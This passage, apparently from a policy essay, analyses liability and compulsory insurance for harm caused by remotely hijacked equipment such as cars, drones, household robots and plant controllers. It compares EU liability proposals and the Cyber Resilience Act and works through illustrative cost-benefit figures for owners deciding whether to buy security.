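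This changed after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, when many insurers began refusing customers who lacked a second login check. That precaution would have hindered the hackers in Ukraine and Poland. The broker Marsh McLennan later compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims and reported in 2023 that organisations which systematically locked down their computers' settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. This suggests that insurers can identify safer customers, but not that insurance made them safer, since well-run companies may do many other things right.

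Customers' answers to questionnaires can also be wrong. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had falsely claimed to use a second login check throughout its systems. The company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover gives customers a reason to answer honestly, but if the attack had injured someone, cancelling the policy would also have removed a source of compensation for the victim. Compulsory insurance should therefore make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the dishonest customer, as British law does for self-driving cars.

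### New exclusions for AI

Insurers are starting to exclude AI as well. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and its definition of generative AI includes models that produce computer code.

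The drafters of the exclusion probably had customers' own chatbots in mind. But an insurer could argue that it also applies to a hijack in which hackers had an AI write the attack scripts, as some have done for Siemens controllers. If courts accepted this, a liability rule limited to hijacks by AI, as Buterin proposed, would apply in exactly the cases that the owner's policy excluded. A legislature could prevent this by forbidding the exclusion in compulsory policies.

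### Who could be required to insure

Cars need the least change because most countries already require car insurance that covers injuries to other people. A legislature would only have to stop insurers from excluding hijacks. Required insurance could also work for commercial drones if the policy included the hijacking cover that operators now buy separately.

Large chemical plants and investor-owned utilities are good candidates too. They can afford the premiums, and insurers already send engineers to inspect such sites for fire risks, so the engineers could check the controllers on the same visit. The required limit would have to reflect how many neighbours an explosion could injure. Small towns might insure through the shared pools that many American local governments already use. A pool could hire one security contractor for all its members, although a flaw in that contractor's systems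 would then expose them all.

Manufacturers that run backends are the most useful group to insure, but also the hardest, because losses from one breach could exceed what private insurers will cover. A requirement that they carry insurance would need a coverage limit that the market can supply, with government reinsurance of the kind RAND suggested for losses above it.

Home insurance could cover harm from hijacked household robots if insurers were required to include it. If a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a hijack that causes a $500,000 injury, the expected cost is $5 a year. That would add little to a home insurance premium, but it is too small to justify a separate policy. Routers aren't worth insuring, because a policy would cost more to administer than the few dollars of harm it covered.

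## Deciding which equipment a rule should cover

A law that made owners liable for hijacks, or required them to carry insurance for hijacks, would have to say which equipment it covered. Between 2019 and 2025, European lawmakers and their advisers drafted several ways to define which technology is covered by liability rules for AI and other new technology. A legislature could borrow these definitions, but most of them suit accidents better than hijacks.

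### Weight, speed and public places

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), written for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommends strict liability for technology that operates in non-private places and can typically cause significant harm. The group was thinking mainly of vehicles and drones. It also suggested covering objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery robots, in areas where they could hurt other people. It considered smart home appliances poor candidates for strict liability. It had doubts about stationary surgical and industrial robots, because they endanger few people and most of those people already have a claim under a contract or a workers' compensation scheme.

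Weight and speed are sensible measures for accidents because they determine how hard a machine can hit someone, but they are a poor guide to the harm a hijacker could do. A PLC never moves, yet a hijacker may be able to use one to release toxic gas. The public-place test would also leave out most household robots, whose most likely victims are the people who live with them.

The Expert Group debated whether the owner or the producer should be strictly liable. The producer can usually prevent accidents more cheaply, but the owner decides when and where the machine runs, and would pay for the producer's insurance through a higher price. The group settled on the "operator", meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the machine's operation. A frontend operator decides how to use the machine, like someone who sends a self-driving car to the shops. A backend operator continuously shapes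 how it works, for example by updating its maps and software. If a machine has both, the group would hold liable the one with more control over the risk.

### The European Parliament's hijack clause

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators of "high-risk" AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators could plead force majeure, but they could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful. The regulation would cap their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses.

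An annex was supposed to list the high-risk systems, but Parliament adopted it empty. In May 2020, Axel Voss, the member in charge, had written a draft for the European Parliament (2020) with five entries: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning machines for public places. The draft did not include routers, hospital pumps, plant controllers or ordinary cars. It would therefore have excluded the 2020 Nissan Leaf, even though researchers have turned that car's steering wheel remotely.

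The adopted text defines high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random" and beyond what people can reasonably expect. This definition fits faulty software better than hijacking, because a hijacker chooses a target and may be best served by a machine that obeys every command predictably.

For AI systems not on the list, the court would presume that the operator was at fault. Operators could escape liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. Under Article 8(3), if a third party interfered with the system "by modifying its functioning or its effects", the operator would still have to pay when the third party could not be traced or had no money. Voss's draft had mentioned only "functioning". Adding "effects" probably matters for stolen passwords, since an intruder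 who logs in as the owner may not change how the system functions.

Article 8(3) is similar to Buterin's rule, but it requires the hijacked equipment to contain the AI, whereas his rule requires the hijacker to be an AI. A robot vacuum that finds its own way around a house would probably fall under Article 8(3). A town's pump controlled by an ordinary PLC probably wouldn't, because the European Parliament defined an AI system as one that simulates intelligence and has some autonomy.

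The clause would also have given careful owners little protection. Police rarely find hijackers, so a family that had installed every update would usually have had to pay for what its hijacked vacuum did. The defence for careful owners would have helped mainly when the hijacker could pay, when the victim would have less need to sue the family. A court might have avoided this result by relying on the article's title, "Fault-based liability", but the clause makes the operator "nonetheless" liable.

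### The withdrawn directive and the Cyber Resilience Act's exclusions

The Commission responded in September 2022 with a much milder proposal, which would not have made anyone strictly liable. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their harm, and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

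In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw even this proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Since a proposal that mostly concerned evidence failed, strict liability for millions of owners would probably be even harder to pass.

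Academic support for strict liability continued. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament, recommended it for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator for each. The study found that neither the withdrawn proposal nor the new product liability directive dealt adequately with those systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*.

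The Cyber Resilience Act, which did become law, instead covers nearly every product that connects to a device or network, but excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products. In the Act's recitals, the European Union explains that these products already have their own security rules. The Commission can exclude more products if other EU rules protect them at least as well. Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the Act covers a wellness tracker but not a certified medical device.

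These exclusions save manufacturers from following two sets of technical rules for one product. They would be a poor model for a liability rule, because an injured pedestrian needs compensation whether or not the car had type approval. The recitals also describe security duties and liability as complementary.

### Six criteria

A better test would use six criteria for each kind of equipment: how much harm one device can do, whether a victim can trace the device to its owner, who can prevent the hijack, whether the owner can pay for the harm or insure against it, what security duties already exist, and how many devices one flaw can expose. The table applies these criteria to six kinds of equipment, using EU law for the existing duties.

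| Equipment | Harm from one device | Traceable to owner | Who can prevent the hijack | Owner's ability to pay or insure | Existing security duties | Devices exposed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | A tiny share of an attack | Rarely worth the cost | Mainly the manufacturer | Can pay its share; too small to insure | Manufacturer, from December 2027 | Up to millions |
| Cars | Several deaths | Yes, by number plate | Mainly the manufacturer | Compulsory insurance | Manufacturer, for newer cars | Up to millions |
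| Home robots | Serious injury, often to the owner's family | Yes | Mainly the manufacturer | Uncertain home insurance | Manufacturer, but weak on physical safety | Thousands |
| Drones | Death; collision with an aircraft | Usually, by registration | Manufacturer; the operator chooses where to fly | Good for companies, poor for many hobbyists | Manufacturer; operator for riskier flights | One drone or a company's fleet |
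| Hospital devices | Death of a patient | Yes | Manufacturer; the hospital can isolate devices | Good for large hospitals | Manufacturer; larger hospitals | Every similar device on a network |
| Plant controllers | Many deaths | Yes | Mainly the operator | Good for large companies, poor for small towns | Larger operators | Usually one site, or every site a contractor set up |

Adding up scores for each kind of equipment would be a mistake. Cars do well on harm, traceability and insurance, but their owners can prevent few hijacks, so making owners liable would compensate victims without making cars much safer. For routers, the question of who should pay does not arise, because the harm from each device is too small to justify a lawsuit.

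A drafter should distinguish preventing a hijack from preventing the injury, as the drone row shows. Preventing a drone hijack is mainly up to the manufacturer, but the operator can prevent the injury by keeping the drone away from crowds.

### When an owner would pay for security

The criteria on harm, prevention and ability to pay fit into one condition. Suppose security costs an owner c a year and reduces the yearly chance of a harmful hijack by Δp. H is the damages the owner would owe, and A is the most the owner could pay. A strictly liable owner who compares only the costs will buy the security if

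c < Δp × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. The driver has no insurance, and the utility is a large gas company whose hijacked controllers could cause an explosion.

| | Household with a router | Driver | Gas utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of security, c | €20 | €10 | €200,000 |
| Fall in the yearly chance of a hijack, Δp | 1 in 40 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
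| Damages owed, H | €70 | €5 million | €1 billion |
| Most the owner can pay, A | €20,000 | €50,000 | €600 million |
| Expected saving, Δp × min(H, A) | €1.75 | Half a cent | €600,000 |
| Buys the security? | No | No | Yes |

The household can easily pay €70, so compulsory insurance would not change its decision. Spending €20 would make sense only if the household owed more than €800. For the driver, Δp is small because a strong password and prompt updates block only a few of the routes into the car. Even a driver with unlimited money would save only 50 cents a year. The gas utility buys the security, and would do so as long as it could pay more than €200 million.

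Under this condition, the number of devices that one flaw exposes also matters. A breach of a carmaker's servers could make H far larger than A, so even a rich carmaker may have too little reason to secure those servers.

Nobody knows Δp very well, and many owners would never hear that the law had changed. For an insured owner, the right-hand side is the premium discount, so the condition fails if the insurer cannot see what the owner has done about security. The condition also assumes that whoever decides about security bears the loss, which isn't true of a town council whose residents pay the damages.

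### AI hijackers or all hijackers

Buterin's rule applies only when an AI takes over the equipment. Suppose the gas utility expects a court to find that an AI was responsible in a quarter of hijacks. Its expected saving then falls from €600,000 to €150,000 a year, and it no longer buys the security. The utility needs the same security whether the hijacker is an AI or a person, so limiting the rule to AI takeovers weakens the incentive to buy it.

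If a rule covers all hijacks, courts don't have to decide which ones count as hijacks by an AI when people use AI tools, as the hackers who targeted Siemens controllers did. The best argument for covering only hijacks by AIs is that a victim can sue a human hijacker but not an AI. However, a foreign intelligence officer is no easier to sue than an AI, and an AI may have a developer who can pay.

### Strict liability, negligence and a defence for careful operators

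Under negligence, an owner who takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the full chance of a hijack, p, replaces Δp in the condition. Negligence can therefore motivate some owners who are too poor for strict liability to motivate them. But the victim has to prove carelessness, usually from records that the owner holds. Making the owner prove reasonable care instead, as the Rome Convention does for aircraft and the European Parliament proposed for lower-risk AI, seems a good compromise for owners who cannot pay for the worst case.

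The Parliament's defence for careful operators is useful because it sets out what a household should do. Its requirement to install all available updates suits a robot vacuum, but it suits a PLC less well because PLCs are hard to update and keeping them off the open internet matters more. A legislature should therefore write separate conditions for each kind of equipment.

### Caps

A complete defence leaves the victim with nothing, so a lower cap for careful operators may be better. The wording of the cap matters a great deal. In the European Parliament's version, one paragraph sets the €2 million limit for "an affected person", but under the next, the combined compensation for several people must not exceed the maximum. Suppose an explosion at the gas utility injures 400 people with average losses of €2.5 million. If €2 million is the limit for everyone together, each person gets €5,000,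 and the utility's saving from better security falls to €2,000 a year. If it is the limit for each person, the utility owes €800 million, more than it can pay, so the cap does not weaken its incentive to improve security. The recitals justify the low ceiling on the ground that it concerns harm to a single person, which supports the per-person reading.

A cap could also reward compliance if it applied only to operators that meet their security duties. If their total liability were capped at €50 million, the gas utility's expected payment would be €50,000 a year if it complied and €1.2 million if it did not. Complying would save it €1.15 million a year, nearly twice as much as under ordinary strict liability.

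Someone else would have to compensate victims for losses above the cap. Voss's draft rejected permanent public funds and trusted insurers to develop the cover needed. The adopted text also opposed a publicly funded EU scheme, though it encouraged countries to set up temporary funds after exceptional events. Many insurers have since excluded hacking from their policies, so a legislature that adopted this kind of cap should create a compensation fund at the same time.

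### Making the backend operator pay

European proposals offer three ways to divide liability between an owner and a backend operator. One, from the Expert Group, is to hold liable whoever has more control over the risk. That is fair, but a victim may need a lawsuit to find out who that is, and during a hijack perhaps neither the owner nor the operator controls the machine. The group therefore preferred that legislators name the defendant in advance. It gave the example of the company that runs a self-driving car and enters it in the national register. A similar rule could cover drones, but household robots would need a register first.

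The European Parliament would instead make all operators jointly and severally liable, then divide the cost between them according to their control. The victim could sue whichever operator was easiest to find. But if one operator could not pay, the others would have to cover its share, so a family could owe the full damages if its robot's manufacturer went bankrupt. Bertolini's proposal to hold a single operator responsible would protect the family, provided the law made the manufacturer that operator.

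A simple rule for hijacks would make the backend operator pay the victim unless it proves that the hijacker got in another way, such as through a password that the owner reused. The backend operator has the server records, so it can investigate more easily than the victim or the owner.

The new product liability directive already treats many of a manufacturer's servers as components of the product, but it still requires a defect. If a criminal tricks a well-trained employee into revealing a password and then sends commands to 10,000 robots, the manufacturer could argue that neither the robots nor the servers were defective. Strict liability for backend operators would remove that argument. It would also cover a robotaxi company that did not build its cars.

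### Covering everything or nothing

The best argument for covering all equipment is that hijackers can target whatever a list leaves out. Voss's list contained no industrial controllers, which hackers have since attacked repeatedly. A hijacker can also use an exempt device to reach a covered one, for example by going through an engineer's home router into a chemical plant. Buterin wanted a "very broad incentive" to secure the world's infrastructure, and a universal rule would provide one without requiring anyone to predict the next target.

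Supporters could add that small liabilities might reach manufacturers through contracts. Suppose each household's expected liability is €3.50 a year. A company with 10 million routers in use could promise to pay these claims, at an expected cost of €35 million a year. Halving the risk would then save it €17.5 million a year, which in theory is a strong incentive to make its routers more secure. But this depends on customers choosing a router for a benefit worth €3.50 a year, which most would never notice. A legislature could instead charge the manufacturer directly, without involving households.

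The European Parliament also suggested a way for a list-based rule to cover AI systems that lawmakers have not yet listed. A system that nobody had yet assessed would become subject to strict liability if it repeatedly caused serious harm. This would work for machines that malfunction often, but it would come too late for a chemical plant, where the first successful hijack could be catastrophic.

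The case for no new rule is stronger than it was in 2020. The European Parliament itself thought ordinary fault-based law was usually enough for harm by hackers, except when the hacker was untraceable or had no money. Manufacturers now have wider liability for insecure products, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027. There are still no well-documented deaths from remote hijacks of cars, medical devices or plant controllers. Waiting a few years would show how well the new laws work and avoid giving manufacturers a chance to shift claims onto owners' insurers.

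But the exception for untraceable or penniless hackers covers most of the hijackers a victim is likely to face. Product liability also does little about a company that connects a non-defective controller to the open internet, and the manufacturer's new security duties don't stop the company from doing so.
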